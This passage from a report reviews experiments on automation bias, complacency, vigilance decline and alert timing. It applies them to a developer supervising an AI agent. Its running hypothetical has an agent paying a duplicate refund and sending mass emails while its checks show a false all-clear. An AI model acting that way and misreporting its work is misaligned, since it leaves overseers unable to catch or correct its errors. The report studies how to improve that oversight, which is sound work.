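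Anyone who agreed with the AI would have been right on every misplaced-box trial. The people who erred had looked for themselves. They probably found a perfect bar in the box and concluded that the AI had raised a false alarm. Müller and colleagues cite a similar result from mammography, where marks on healthy tissue led readers to clear patients who had cancer elsewhere in the image. A developer could make the same mistake by reading the receipts file, finding nothing wrong and dismissing the failed check. Partial checking can be worse than none if the person treats the absence of a fault in one place as evidence that there are no faults elsewhere.

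### Searching a room with an augmented-reality headset

Warden and colleagues studied search on a larger scale. They spread 48 objects, each built from five toy bricks, around half a room at three heights. A student wearing a headset studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then had to find it. She searched either unaided or with one of three cues:

- an arrow that always pointed towards the target as she turned her head;
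- a small map of the room with the target marked on it;
- an icon, which was a picture of the target that stayed in view but gave no location.

For 28 of the 56 students in the analysis, the cue was always right. For the other 28, who were warned in the instructions that it might be wrong, it was wrong on 2 of the 12 trials with each cue. On those trials, the room contained a look-alike instead of the target. The arrow or map indicated this look-alike, which differed from the target in two ways, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue object that stood for "not present".

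A simple model explains why the arrow is useful. If a person inspects objects one at a time and takes T seconds over each, she will on average go through half of them:

search time = a + nT / 2

Here n is the number of objects and a is the time needed to confirm the target and respond. With 48 objects at an estimated 0.4 seconds each, the inspection takes a little under 10 seconds. The arrow reduces the inspection to a single object, and it did save about 10 seconds compared with unaided search. The icon made people more accurate but slower than having no cue, since they still had to search and also had to compare each candidate with a picture.

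In the group with fallible cues, accuracy with the arrow was 89% when the arrow was right and 13% when it was wrong. Accuracy was almost the same with a wrong map as with a wrong arrow. With the icon, accuracy fell from 80% when the icon was right to 43% when it was wrong. One sentence in the paper gives the second icon figure as 57%, but the paper later uses an error rate of about 60%, which fits 43%. Each person had only two wrong-cue trials per cue, so the arrow's 13% is about 7 correct responses out of 56.

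Despite this collapse, the arrow was the better aid on average. Counting right and wrong cues together, people were correct about 76% of the time with the arrow, 74% with the icon and 65% unaided. If people's accuracy after right cues and after wrong cues stayed the same as cue reliability changed, they would do better with the arrow than the icon whenever cues were right more than about 77% of the time. This comparison counts all errors as equally bad. If accepting a look-alike does far more damage than missing a real target, the icon could be preferable even when cues are right 83% of the time.

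A student who picks the look-alike may have followed the arrow without checking, or she may have checked and misjudged. Warden and colleagues use response times and error rates to separate the two. People were slower when the cue was wrong, even with the arrow, so following was not entirely blind. To estimate how much of the error was blind following, they treat the unaided error rate, which they put at around 30%, as ordinary misjudgement. They attribute the rest, about half of the errors with the icon and most of those with the arrow and the map, to automation bias.

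The subtraction is rough and probably overstates blind following. Most unaided trials had a true target somewhere in the room, whereas every wrong-cue trial presented a near copy of a missing target. People would probably have misjudged the near copy more than 30% of the time even if they had examined it carefully. The arrow and the icon also differed in more than how strongly they directed attention. With the icon, students could compare the object with a picture in front of them, but with the arrow they had to rely on a memory several seconds old. Some errors with the arrow may have come from people who looked at the object but misremembered the target.

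If memory was part of the problem, a developer would do better with the refund policy open beside the flagged line than with the flagged line alone. The experiment doesn't settle this because no group had both the arrow and the picture.

### Robots that look the wrong way

Cues can also signal what a machine is about to do. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2025) seated volunteers opposite an industrial robot arm that reached for one of six coloured squares. Volunteers had to predict which square the arm would reach for and tap it on a tablet. Responding sooner left them more time for a memory task that followed. A screen on the robot showed cartoon-like eyes looking at the target square, arrows pointing to it, or nothing. On two trials in the middle of the session, the eyes or arrows indicated the wrong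 square.

Only 9 of the 28 people who saw eyes or arrows noticed the misleading cues. Most said they had used the cues sometimes or never, and average trust in the robot rose after the block with the misleading cues. People still looked at the correct square sooner with the eyes than with no cue, so a cue can guide attention without the person consciously using it or checking whether it is right.

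Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, changed the procedure and ran it twice. They told participants what the cues meant, demonstrated them beforehand and made their directions easier to tell apart. In the two runs, 25 of 28 and 22 of 28 people noticed the misleading cues, compared with only 9 of 28 before the changes. Because the changes were made together, the instruction alone may not account for the improvement. The experimenters also asked about faulty behaviour only at the end of the session, so the results depend on memory as well as noticing.

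Until the two errors occurred, people predicted the target sooner with eyes as the cue than with no cue. Over the next six trials, when the cues were right again, both cue groups slowed down and the advantage of the eyes disappeared. In the first run, average trust in the group with eyes fell from 3.75 to 2.36 on a five-point scale. After another block without errors, trust recovered to 3.39 and speed largely recovered too. In the second run, the group with arrows looked at the correct square as early as before the errors but took longer to answer, which suggests that they still looked where the cue pointed but were less willing to act on it.

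These delays measure how a misleading cue affects responses to later, valid cues, not how often the misleading cue itself led people to the wrong square. The task also made errors unusually easy to discover, because within seconds the arm visibly moved to a different square from the one indicated. A developer gets no such visible sign when an AI agent announces that it will "retry a failed refund" and then pays a second one. That developer may be more like the 2025 participants, who were misled twice, mostly without ever realizing it.

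### Judging an AI's highlights

Checking an AI's highlights against the original scene, with the two side by side, is easier than searching a scene with the highlights' help. Müller (2025) studied this kind of checking in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, using three experiments with 33 participants each. Participants saw sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks, first without highlights and then next to copies in which a simulated AI had marked each person it detected. They rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

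Flawless detection was rated about 95. In the first experiment, the rating fell to 66 when the AI missed people who were relatively hard to see and to 54 when it missed people in plain view. In the second, the rating was 79 when the AI marked an object such as a safety vest as a person and 65 when it missed a person. In the third, the rating was 65 when both errors occurred in the same sequence, only about 6 points lower than for a miss alone.

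The position of the missed person affected ratings most. In the first experiment, participants' ratings for hard-to-see misses averaged 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Participants knew that the AI only had to detect people and could not assess danger, but they rated it lower when the missed person was in more danger. This is a bias in evaluating a person detector, though it is close to what Swets and colleagues' rule about costs recommends for a supervisor who has to decide which errors to act on.

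These ratings don't measure how often people detected the AI's errors. A score of 70 for missing a barely visible person might mean that everyone saw the person and took off 25 points, or that some raters took off much more while others also missed the person and took off nothing. The study cannot show how often a train supervisor would spot someone the AI had left unmarked, particularly with a train approaching and no untouched copy of the scene for comparison.

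Some participants praised the AI for marking distant people they could not make out themselves. These marks were correct, but the participants could not verify them and assumed the AI could see better than they could. They might also have praised a false mark on a distant signpost. A developer could similarly trust an agent's warning about code the developer doesn't understand.

### From a few seconds to an afternoon

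Cueing experiments are good at isolating where people direct their attention. Researchers can run two trials that differ only in the position of a cue, such as a red box, and use an eye tracker to record whether the person ever looked at the fault. Few workplace studies could distinguish a developer who never opened the faulty file from one who opened it and missed the fault.

They can do this because the tasks are short and the targets are easy to define. The chocolate inspectors had five seconds per mould, so a misleading cue could waste at most five seconds. The developer might spend an hour in the receipts file and, because of the time spent, become more convinced that the fault must be there. Unlike a scratch on a chocolate bar, an agent's error can also spread while she looks in the wrong place.

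The experiments also require little interpretation. A hair on a chocolate bar is plainly a fault once someone sees it, but the developer can look at the line that sends the second refund and mistake it for a sensible retry. Even a perfectly valid cue would not help her recognize the error. Wrong advice about what to do, rather than where to look, is a separate problem.

As in most laboratory work, the volunteers had nothing at stake. In most of these experiments, the cues misled them on between a tenth and a half of trials, often enough for them to learn some caution within the hour. Maltz and Shinar's result suggests that a developer whose alerts had pointed to the right file for months would follow the first wrong alert more readily than the volunteers did. But she would also have more reason to search other files, since a mistake would cost her employer money. None of these experiments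 measured how much difference such stakes make.

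## Experiments on monitoring automation while doing another task

Most volunteers in the cueing experiments were already looking for their target when the cue arrived, but the developer is writing a report and first has to decide when to look at the agent's work. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have studied how people make that decision, often with a simplified cockpit on a computer screen.

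### The Multi-Attribute Task Battery

The Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a program that NASA published in 1990, shows several flying tasks side by side on one monitor. In one window, the participant uses a joystick to keep a drifting target at the centre. In another, the participant keeps two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and the pumps occasionally fail. A third window has four temperature and pressure gauges, each with a pointer that wavers around the middle of its scale.

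In the monitoring experiments, the participant handles tracking and fuel management by hand while automation monitors the gauges. A pointer shifting away from the middle of its gauge counts as a malfunction. The automation normally turns on a red light and corrects the gauge within four seconds. When it misses a malfunction, a green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the program resets the gauge.

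The green light is then a false all-clear, much like the ticks beside the developer's double refund. But the participant can see at a glance that a pointer is out of place, while the developer would have to read code or try the button.

### Steady automation and changeable automation

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports tests of 40 people in two experiments, each with four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first experiment, in which 24 adults worked with one of three kinds of automation. Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions.

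| Automation | Malfunctions it corrected per block | Malfunctions left to the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 14 (87.5%) | 2 |
| Constant, low reliability | 9 (56.25%) | 7 |
| Variable | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks |

People with variable automation caught about 82% of the malfunctions left to them, compared with about 33% for people with constant automation. The groups did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes but did in every later block. The two constant groups performed about equally, so a higher number of failures does not explain why the variable group caught more.

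Parasuraman and his co-workers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who meet something under unchanging conditions form a fixed view of it early and stop re-examining it. Participants therefore have more reason to keep checking automation whose reliability keeps changing than automation that behaves the same way in every block.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to handle every malfunction themselves. Those who had worked with constant automation improved but still didn't catch up with the others.

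In the second experiment, people only had to watch the gauges, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The failures were therefore easy to see, and people must have missed them in the first experiment because they had other tasks to do.

Even short gaps between glances at the gauges could produce these results. A malfunction lasts ten seconds if no one catches it, so a person who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds and recognises every failure she sees will catch a third of them, about the same as the constant groups. Someone who glanced every 12 seconds would catch about 83%, close to the variable group's rate. These intervals are only illustrations, since the experimenters did not record where people looked, and a wavering pointer may take more than one glance to judge.

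How harshly to judge the participants also depends on their instructions. The experimenters told them that the monitoring was automated and that they should focus on tracking and fuel, but also that the automation was not completely reliable and they must supervise it. The experimenters did not tell them how much tracking performance to give up to catch a malfunction. The developer is in much the same position when her employer wants both the report and the refund code by the end of the afternoon.

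### Nearly perfect systems and the first failure

Even the more reliable automation in that experiment failed every five minutes on average. Workplace equipment usually fails far less often, and supervisors may have seen no failures before a serious one occurs.

*Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) reports two studies in which people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems. Participants trusted the more reliable systems more, and monitoring got worse as trust rose. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman had included only one failure in a half-hour session. People were more likely to miss it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

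Each participant can be tested on a first failure only once, because afterwards she knows that the system can fail. Measuring the detection rate for first failures precisely therefore requires many participants. An average over many failures can hide how badly people do on the first. In the 1992 data, the variable group needed about 40 minutes and many failures before its detection rate passed 80%. If an AI agent works well for months before its first serious error, its supervisor could face that error without any practice at catching its failures.

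Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared two kinds of first failure that could follow a run of correct advice. The aid can give wrong advice, which they treat as a trigger for automation bias, or no advice, which they treat as a test of complacency. The developer's agent could fail in either way, by recommending the wrong fix or by finishing without mentioning the double refund.

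### Vigilance decline and rare targets

People also miss rare errors for reasons that have nothing to do with a second task. To catch an error, a supervisor has to check the right thing in time and then recognise what she sees:

chance of catching an error = chance of checking in time × chance of recognising the error when checking

If the developer opens half of the agent's changes and recognises 70% of the faults in them, she catches 35% of all the faults. The competing tasks in the battery mainly reduce how much people check. Tiredness can reduce both how much they check and how many faults they recognise in what they check. When errors are rare, people can recognise fewer of them even if they look at everything.

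Vigilance decline is the fall in detection during a long watch. Mackworth's volunteers, who watched a clock for double jumps, missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with little change after that. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about armoured-vehicle crews, people are poorly suited to monitoring for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep.

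The decline can begin in less than half an hour. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review that found the decline within 5 to 15 minutes in military, medical, nuclear, air-traffic and lifeguarding work. They argue that attention may have a biological limit that training and motivation cannot raise much, though they regard this as an open question.

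Sharpe and his co-authors also report that effect sizes in this research often exceed 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and conclude that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance. Their measure, partial eta squared, doesn't support that conclusion because it leaves out variation from other sources before calculating the share explained by time on task. In studies that test the same people repeatedly, these sources usually include stable differences between individuals. They acknowledge that experienced operators in some jobs can compensate for the decline in performance, and that laboratory results do not always carry over.

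In *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), 131 people switched between surveillance tasks for several simulated drones with help from automation, which is closer to the developer's situation. Their accuracy on the harder task still fell over time, particularly when the automation was less reliable. They also depended less on the automation as the session went on, so growing complacency does not explain the decline.

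The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Their volunteers looked for tools among other overlapping objects on a noisy background, a task similar to screening baggage X-rays.

| Share of images with a target | Share of targets missed |
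|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

The volunteers looked at every image, so they missed targets because they failed to recognize them, not because they failed to check. When targets are rare, people give up on each image sooner and more readily answer "nothing there". Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that false alarms fell as misses rose, which suggests a shift in criterion more than a loss of sensitivity. Under detection theory, some shift of this kind is appropriate when faults become rarer. It is a mistake only if the volunteers moved the criterion further than the harm from a miss justified, and a miss in the laboratory does almost no harm.

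Some of the misses may also have been accidental responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a simpler search when people could correct their last answer. A developer who has clicked "approve" thirty times in a row could also click it again by accident, or she could stop reading each request too soon.

The effect is another reason to distrust catch rates from experiments with many faults. The pharmacists in Kim and colleagues' study would probably have missed a larger share of the wrong drugs if wrong drugs had been rarer, even with the same aid.

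### How false alarms and misses affect the other task

An imperfect alert can also disrupt the supervisor's manual work. Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and colleagues studied this with a simulated drone. Participants flew it through a series of legs, searched the ground for targets and monitored the drone's system gauges. Some had no automation for the gauges, some had a perfect alert, and two other groups had an alert that was 60% reliable. The alert's threshold was low for one of these two groups, which produced false alarms, and high for the other, which produced misses.

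The experimenters tracked participants' eyes. People with the miss-prone alert spent less time looking at the ground, presumably because they were checking the gauges for failures the alert might miss. People with the alert prone to false alarms were slower to look at the gauges when it sounded. As Meyer's distinction predicts, misses reduced reliance and false alarms reduced compliance. Dixon and Wickens found a similar pattern in two experiments published in 2006. When aids were unreliable, false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks.

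A supervisor can therefore catch more of the problems an alert misses but do worse on her other task. If the developer reads every unflagged change because the tests once missed a bug, her report will be late. An evaluation that counts only the bugs she finds would still show an improvement.

In a 2007 experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley, false alarms hurt performance more than misses did on the task the alert was supposed to help with, and at least as much on the other task. People whose alert was prone to false alarms were less willing to respond to it and, contrary to the theory, also less willing to trust it when it was silent. The participants seem to have judged the alert as good or bad overall.

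By contrast, Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* reports that in a simulated cockpit with traffic alerts, an alert setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the pilots' concurrent task.

The type of false alarm might explain part of the difference. When a traffic alert sounds and two aircraft pass close together without conflict, the pilot can see why it sounded. But when an alarm sounds for a gauge that reads normally, the alarm seems broken. Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that how much people depend on automation varies with how obvious its errors are. If this explanation is right, the developer would tolerate a warning about an unusual but legitimate refund more readily than a warning about a database called "scratch". We can't infer from either result how many false alarms from an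 AI agent a supervisor would tolerate.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

People who design alerts often repeat that automation must be at least 70% reliable to be worth having. The figure comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007). Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 20 studies in which people worked with an imperfect diagnostic aid. For each comparison, they plotted the difference in performance with and without the aid against the aid's reliability. A straight line through the points crossed zero at about 70%. Below that level, people with an aid did worse on average than people without one.

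The aid's reliability affected performance more when people had a heavy workload. Wickens and Dixon took this to mean that busy people depended on even an imperfect aid to protect their performance on other tasks.

The crossing point is an average over particular tasks, and several factors would move it, including how well people detect faults without help. A mediocre alert could help a developer who would notice only 20% of faults alone, but it would be useless to one who would notice 95%.

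The mix of false alarms and missed faults also matters. Suppose that 50 of 100 actions are faulty. An alert that flags all 50 and also 30 sound actions is right about 70% of them. An alert that flags only 20 of the faulty actions is also right about 70%. A developer who checks only flagged actions could catch every fault with the first alert but would miss 30 with the second.

The base rate matters as well, since even an alert that never sounds counts as highly reliable when harm is rare.

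This 70% also differs from the 70% in Schuler's analysis, which is a predictive value. With the lower criterion, the refund alert is well above this 70% but far below Schuler's. A shop choosing an alert for its agent would learn more by comparing faults caught, false alarms and progress on other work with and without the alert.

### What RoboLeader's explanations changed

The automation in these experiments flags problems but gives no reasons. RoboLeader, a software agent from US Army research, recommends what to do and can explain why, so its recommendations are more like the developer's approval requests. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) used it in two experiments on how explanations affect what they call complacent behaviour.

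Participants supervised a convoy made up of a manned ground vehicle, an unmanned ground vehicle and a small unmanned aircraft. Their screen showed a map of the route, messages from RoboLeader and from the command, and views from the vehicles' cameras. At certain points RoboLeader suggested a change to the planned route, which participants had to accept or reject. Some of the suggestions were wrong. Meanwhile, participants had to search the camera views for targets.

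The experimenters gave different groups different amounts of explanation. At the lowest level, RoboLeader recommended a change without giving a reason. At the middle level, it added the reason, such as a hazard on the current route. At the highest level, it also gave the age of the hazard report. This detail was relevant but hard to use, because fog reported an hour earlier might have cleared or might still be there.

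Wright and her co-workers counted the wrong suggestions that participants accepted and the correct ones they rejected. Both counts are necessary because a person who rejected everything would never follow wrong advice but would still be a poor supervisor. The researchers also timed each decision. Accepting bad advice quickly suggests that the person hardly considered it, while accepting it slowly suggests that they considered it and misjudged.

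In the first experiment, the map showed information about the current route only. People who saw RoboLeader's reasons followed wrong advice less uncritically than people who saw no reasons. Much of this benefit disappeared when the age of the report was added, because people could not tell what it implied. They behaved more complacently again and performed worse, and their trust matched the agent's actual quality less well.

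In the second experiment, the map showed information about both the current and suggested routes. The reasons RoboLeader gave had little effect on complacent behaviour, and individual differences mattered more. Wright and her co-workers measured several traits, including working memory, spatial ability and a general tendency towards complacency.

A plausible explanation is that participants whose map showed only their current route needed RoboLeader's stated reason to judge its suggestion, while those who could see both routes could compare them directly. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about the surroundings can offset some of the harm from confusing explanations. This conclusion rests partly on comparing two separate experiments, which is weaker evidence than comparing groups within one experiment.

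The developer's closest equivalent to the second map is a display of the refund policy and the proposed code change next to the agent's reasons. The reasons alone may help if they are short and she knows what each one implies. A line such as "based on payment data from an earlier session" might affect her as the age of the fog report affected the participants, leaving her with a doubt that she can't resolve but can dismiss by clicking "approve".

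RoboLeader's messages were short and followed a fixed format, whereas an AI agent writes its own explanations. The experiments show how the amount of explanation affects a busy supervisor, but not how well the supervisor resists wrong advice when it comes with a fluent explanation based on the same mistake.

Wright and her co-workers also use the word "complacent" more broadly than this report does. A participant who accepts a wrong route after reading a reason for it may have checked carefully, and her mistake could be automation bias or an ordinary misjudgement of unclear evidence.

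### Supervising several robots

A developer may run several agents at once, and each then becomes the others' second task. Engineers estimate how many machines one person can handle with the fan-out model. Neglect time is how long a robot can run before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person takes to deal with it:

maximum number of robots = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

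If an agent works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, a developer could in theory run ten. This assumes that she knows at once which agent needs her and that no two need her at the same time. A later version of the model adds waiting time to the interaction time, counting the time problems spend in a queue, the time to work out what a robot has been doing and the time to fix the problem. With two extra minutes of waiting, she could run only four agents. *Show Me What's Wrong* (Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues, 2024) reports that the researchers who added waiting time found that it cut the number of vehicles an operator could manage by 36% to 67%.

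Bahodi and her co-workers had novices supervise three or six simulated robots. The robots followed planned routes on a map, and every five seconds another one strayed. A stray robot might return to its route on its own or stop completely. In half the conditions, a warning also appeared in a list beside the map. In the other half, participants had to notice the deviation on the map. Every participant worked in all four conditions and earned points for keeping the robots on course.

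Participants tended to concentrate on the list of warnings when the system displayed it. This is sensible if the list includes every problem, but otherwise the supervisor may neglect the map where the missing problems appear, just as soldiers in Yeh and Wickens's study overlooked threats that had no cue. The difficulty of the task also affected how willing participants were to let the robots act by themselves.

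The experiment does not measure that risk, because the warnings accompanied real deviations. The total number of problems also stayed the same when the number of robots doubled, so each robot strayed about every 15 seconds in a group of three and every 30 seconds in a group of six. Participants had more robots to watch but no more problems to solve, whereas a developer who doubles the number of agents usually has more problems to solve as well.

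### Is infrequent checking a mistake?

Researchers disagree about what the missed gauges in the 1993 experiment prove. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats complacency as a problem of attention. People with several tasks shift their attention from the automated one to those they do by hand, so they miss failures they would otherwise have seen easily. Parasuraman and Manzey find that this happens to experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it. They see automation bias as an overlapping problem in which attention is also central.

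Eye tracking gives this view some support. In a 2005 study by Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman, an automated aid failed to flag a conflict, and the air-traffic controllers who missed it had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki accept that people look less often but deny that this shows a fault in them. A person with four gauges, two fuel tanks and a moving target can look at only one thing at a time. If failures are rare and the other tasks need constant attention, the best policy is to look at the gauges only now and then, and even someone who follows it perfectly will miss failures that occur between looks. In a passage from 2000, quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they object that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals when the real cause may be poor system design. On their view, an experimenter can call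 someone complacent only after working out how often that person should have looked, as in the calculation of when a check is worth making.

The experiment gives some evidence that participants monitored the automation reasonably and some that they checked it too rarely. They had been told to focus on the manual tasks and had no stated penalty for missing a malfunction, so looking every half minute may have been a reasonable reading of their instructions. However, the variable group caught far more failures, and its tracking and fuel management were no worse. The constant groups could apparently have looked more often with little or no harm to their other tasks. This is uncertain, because an experiment with only 24 people could have missed a small effect on those tasks.

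The comparison between the two constant groups is harder to reconcile with optimal checking. Someone glancing at a random moment would find an uncorrected failure about one time in 30 with the highly reliable automation and about one time in 9 with the less reliable automation. People with the less reliable automation therefore had much more reason to look, but they did not catch a significantly larger share of the failures.

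Defenders of optimal checking have a better explanation for the variable group. If the automation's quality changes every ten minutes, each look at the gauges is more valuable because it also shows how good the automation currently is. The variable group may therefore have been right to look more often, even though it faced the same average number of failures as the constant groups combined.

*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) offers a third explanation, based on a simulated neural network that learns from experience. The network reproduces the main results, including the effect of variable reliability. In this kind of explanation, people gradually learn not to respond while the automation is in charge, without deciding where to direct their attention or weighing trade-offs. Fitting known results does not prove that people work the same way,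 but it shows that the other two explanations are not the only possible ones.

Counting missed failures cannot settle the dispute, because all three accounts predict that supervisors will miss some. In better experiments, researchers would state the consequences of each error, record every check, and then vary the stakes and the automation's reliability.

| Measurement | Result that would suggest complacency | Result that would suggest sensible checking |
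|---|---|---|
| How often people look, compared with the calculated best rate | Well below it | Close to it |
| Checks after the cost of a miss rises | Little change | More checks |
| Checks after reliability falls and people have had time to notice | Little change | More checks |
| Other work when people must check more | No worse | Worse by more than the extra catches are worth |

Experimenters would also need to ask people how reliable they think the automation is. If someone checks too little because she believes an agent fails once in a thousand jobs, when it fails once in ten, her choice may be sensible given that belief. Experimenters would need to record whether people who looked at a failure recognised it, too, because someone who looks at a wrong pointer reading and does nothing has still checked it.

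Part of this is easier to measure in software work than in a cockpit. A code editor can log which changes a developer opened and for how long, and her employer can plant known faults to see which ones she finds. The best rate of checking is harder to calculate. In the battery, the experimenters chose how often the automation would fail, but nobody knows in advance how often a new agent will make mistakes or how much damage they will do.

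## Experiments on when an alert arrives

In the monitoring experiments, people mostly decided for themselves when to look at the automation. An alert prompts a look at a particular moment, and even a true alert can come at a bad one. Researchers use "timing" to mean three different things:

- *Lead time* is the interval between an alert and the event it refers to. The notice about outgoing e-mail would have helped the developer before the first message went out, but it was nearly useless after the four hundredth.
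- *Point of interruption* is where the supervisor is in her own work. An approval request may reach the developer halfway through a sentence of her report or just after she has finished a page.
- *Order of advice and judgement* is whether she sees the agent's verdict on a change before or after she has formed her own.

A warning that comes early enough to stop the e-mails may still make her lose her place in the report.

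### Cues at the moment a hazard appears

In experiments like Posner's, the best lead time is a fraction of a second. A flash at the edge of vision helps most when the target follows within about 100 to 200 milliseconds, and an arrow that the viewer must interpret works best at about 300, according to the research review in Wolfe, Kosovicheva and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of temporal and spatiotemporal cues on detection of dynamic road hazards*. (Benjamin Wolfe, the lead author, is not the Jeremy Wolfe who studied rare targets.)

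In their own experiment, a hundred licensed drivers watched dashboard-camera clips of real traffic, each with a near-collision developing on the left or right, and pressed a key for that side as fast as they could. Some clips had no cue. In others, a red bar flashed along the bottom of the picture as the hazard began, signaling when to look but not where. In a third set, an expanding red ring appeared as the hazard began. The ring surrounded the hazard in half of these clips and a harmless object on the opposite side in the other half.

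| Cue | Mean response time | Correct side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 ms | 87% |
| Bar (time only) | 481 ms | 85% |
| Ring on the hazard | 479 ms | 88% |
| Ring on a harmless object | 600 ms | 76% |

The bar sped people up as much as a correct ring did, and it could not send them to the wrong side. The misplaced ring clearly reduced accuracy, though the extra 58 milliseconds could be due to chance.

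This comparison favours the bar, because the bar always flashed at the right time, while the ring marked the wrong place in half of its clips. Wolfe and colleagues did not test bars that flashed too early, too late or for no hazard at all. A driver can also take in a road scene almost at a glance. "Check the last change" might be enough for the developer if the change is ten lines long, but not if it covers thirty files. In Warden and colleagues' room of 48 objects, knowing where to look saved about ten seconds.

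Every cue appeared just as the hazard began, so the experiment did not vary lead time. The researchers chose this timing because a car cannot warn of a hazard before there is any sign of it.

### Early and late collision warnings

Simulator studies of collision warnings have varied how early the warning arrives. In *Driver distraction, warning algorithm parameters, and driver response to imminent rear-end collisions* (Lee, McGehee and colleagues, 2002), 120 people drove in a simulator after being told that they were there to judge its realism. A voice occasionally asked them to press a button near the mirror and count how often the digit 4 appeared in a rapidly changing display. Twice, pressing the button also made the car ahead brake hard. Drivers received an early warning, a late warning or no warning.

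| Warning | Average time of warning after the car ahead braked | Time until the driver released the accelerator | Situations ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.15 s | 1.35 s | 8.8% |
| Late | 1.34 s | 2.10 s | 22.5% |
| None | | 2.21 s | 45.5% |

The late warning halved collisions but barely changed the average reaction time, apparently because it reduced the number of very slow responses. In one group of these, drivers took three seconds on average to release the accelerator, and 85% of them crashed. This group included 24 responses without a warning, 7 with the late warning and 3 with the early one. Many drivers had probably noticed the braking car before the late warning sounded, so it mainly helped those who had not. An evaluation of agent alerts that reports only average response times could miss a similar benefit.

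In *Effect of Warning Timing on Collision Avoidance Behavior*, McGehee, Brown and colleagues also found that drivers had fewer and less severe crashes with an earlier warning, this time when the car ahead was stationary.

The warnings got drivers off the accelerator sooner, but did not make them move to the brake any faster. An alert to the developer would similarly save her time in noticing a problem, but she would still have to work out what is wrong and stop it. To prevent the harm, the alert has to satisfy

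time left before the harm > time to notice the alert + time to understand it + time to act.

If a supervisor may take 5 minutes to look at the panel, 8 to understand the code and 1 to stop the run, she needs 14 minutes. The early warning in the simulator came after the car ahead had begun to brake, but it was early relative to the crash. Similarly, an alert that comes ten minutes after an agent misreads the refund policy can still be early if the first refund goes out an hour later.

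Drivers crashed in 38% of their first emergencies and 13% of their second. They looked at the road more the second time, although experiments with AI agents suggest that extra attention after a visible failure can fade quickly. The collision figures also don't account for the additional false alarms that earlier warnings usually bring, since the monitor has less evidence to go on. Lee and colleagues expected nuisance alarms in real cars to make more drivers discount the warnings.

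### How timing changes trust

In a simulator experiment, Genya Abe and John Richardson tested how the timing of collision alarms affects drivers' trust (*The effect of alarm timing on driver behaviour*, 2004). Drivers responded soonest with early alarms and trusted late ones least. Trust fell when the alarm came after the driver had started to brake. *Alarm timing, trust and driver expectation for forward collision warning systems* (Abe and Richardson, 2005) found in a further experiment that how promptly an alarm came affected trust more than how much it improved braking did. A correct but late alarm can therefore lose an attentive driver's trust, even if it would help an inattentive one.

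*The impact of trust on driver response to forward collision warning systems* (Abe, 2005) reports that late alarms could also delay braking when drivers were following at a long distance, perhaps because some of them waited for the alarm.

In *The influence of alarm timing on driver response to collision warning systems following system failure*, Abe and Richardson (2006) then added false and missing alarms. Drivers used to early alarms tended to respond to a false one, and braked late when an alarm failed to come. Drivers used to late alarms were reluctant to respond to a false one and were not affected by a missing one. Drivers with more trust tended to brake later.

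The timing of the alarms therefore affected both compliance and reliance, which in Meyer's account should depend on accuracy. Responding to timing can be sensible, because a late alarm gives an attentive driver no new information and so no reason to wait for it. An early alarm is worth waiting for, but only as long as it works. If the shop moved its alerts earlier in the agent's run, the developer might catch more of the flagged errors and become worse at finding the unflagged ones.

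### Two responses within half a second

An alert with enough lead time can still arrive while the supervisor is responding to something else. When two signals come close together and each needs its own response, people respond more slowly to the second. Psychologists have studied this delay, called the psychological refractory period, since the 1930s. The standard explanation is that people can perceive a second signal while busy with the first, but can select only one response at a time.

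Suppose a volunteer hears a tone and has to say "high" or "low". A letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, and the volunteer has to press the matching key. In this illustration, perceiving each signal takes 100 milliseconds, choosing the word takes 250, choosing the key takes 150, and carrying out either response takes 100.

| Time | Tone task | Letter task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Tone sounds | |
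| 50 ms | | Letter appears |
| 100 ms | She starts choosing the word | |
| 150 ms | | She has recognised the letter but cannot yet choose a key |
| 350 ms | She has chosen the word | She starts choosing the key |
| 450 ms | She says "high" | |
| 500 ms | | She has chosen the key |
| 600 ms | | She presses the key |

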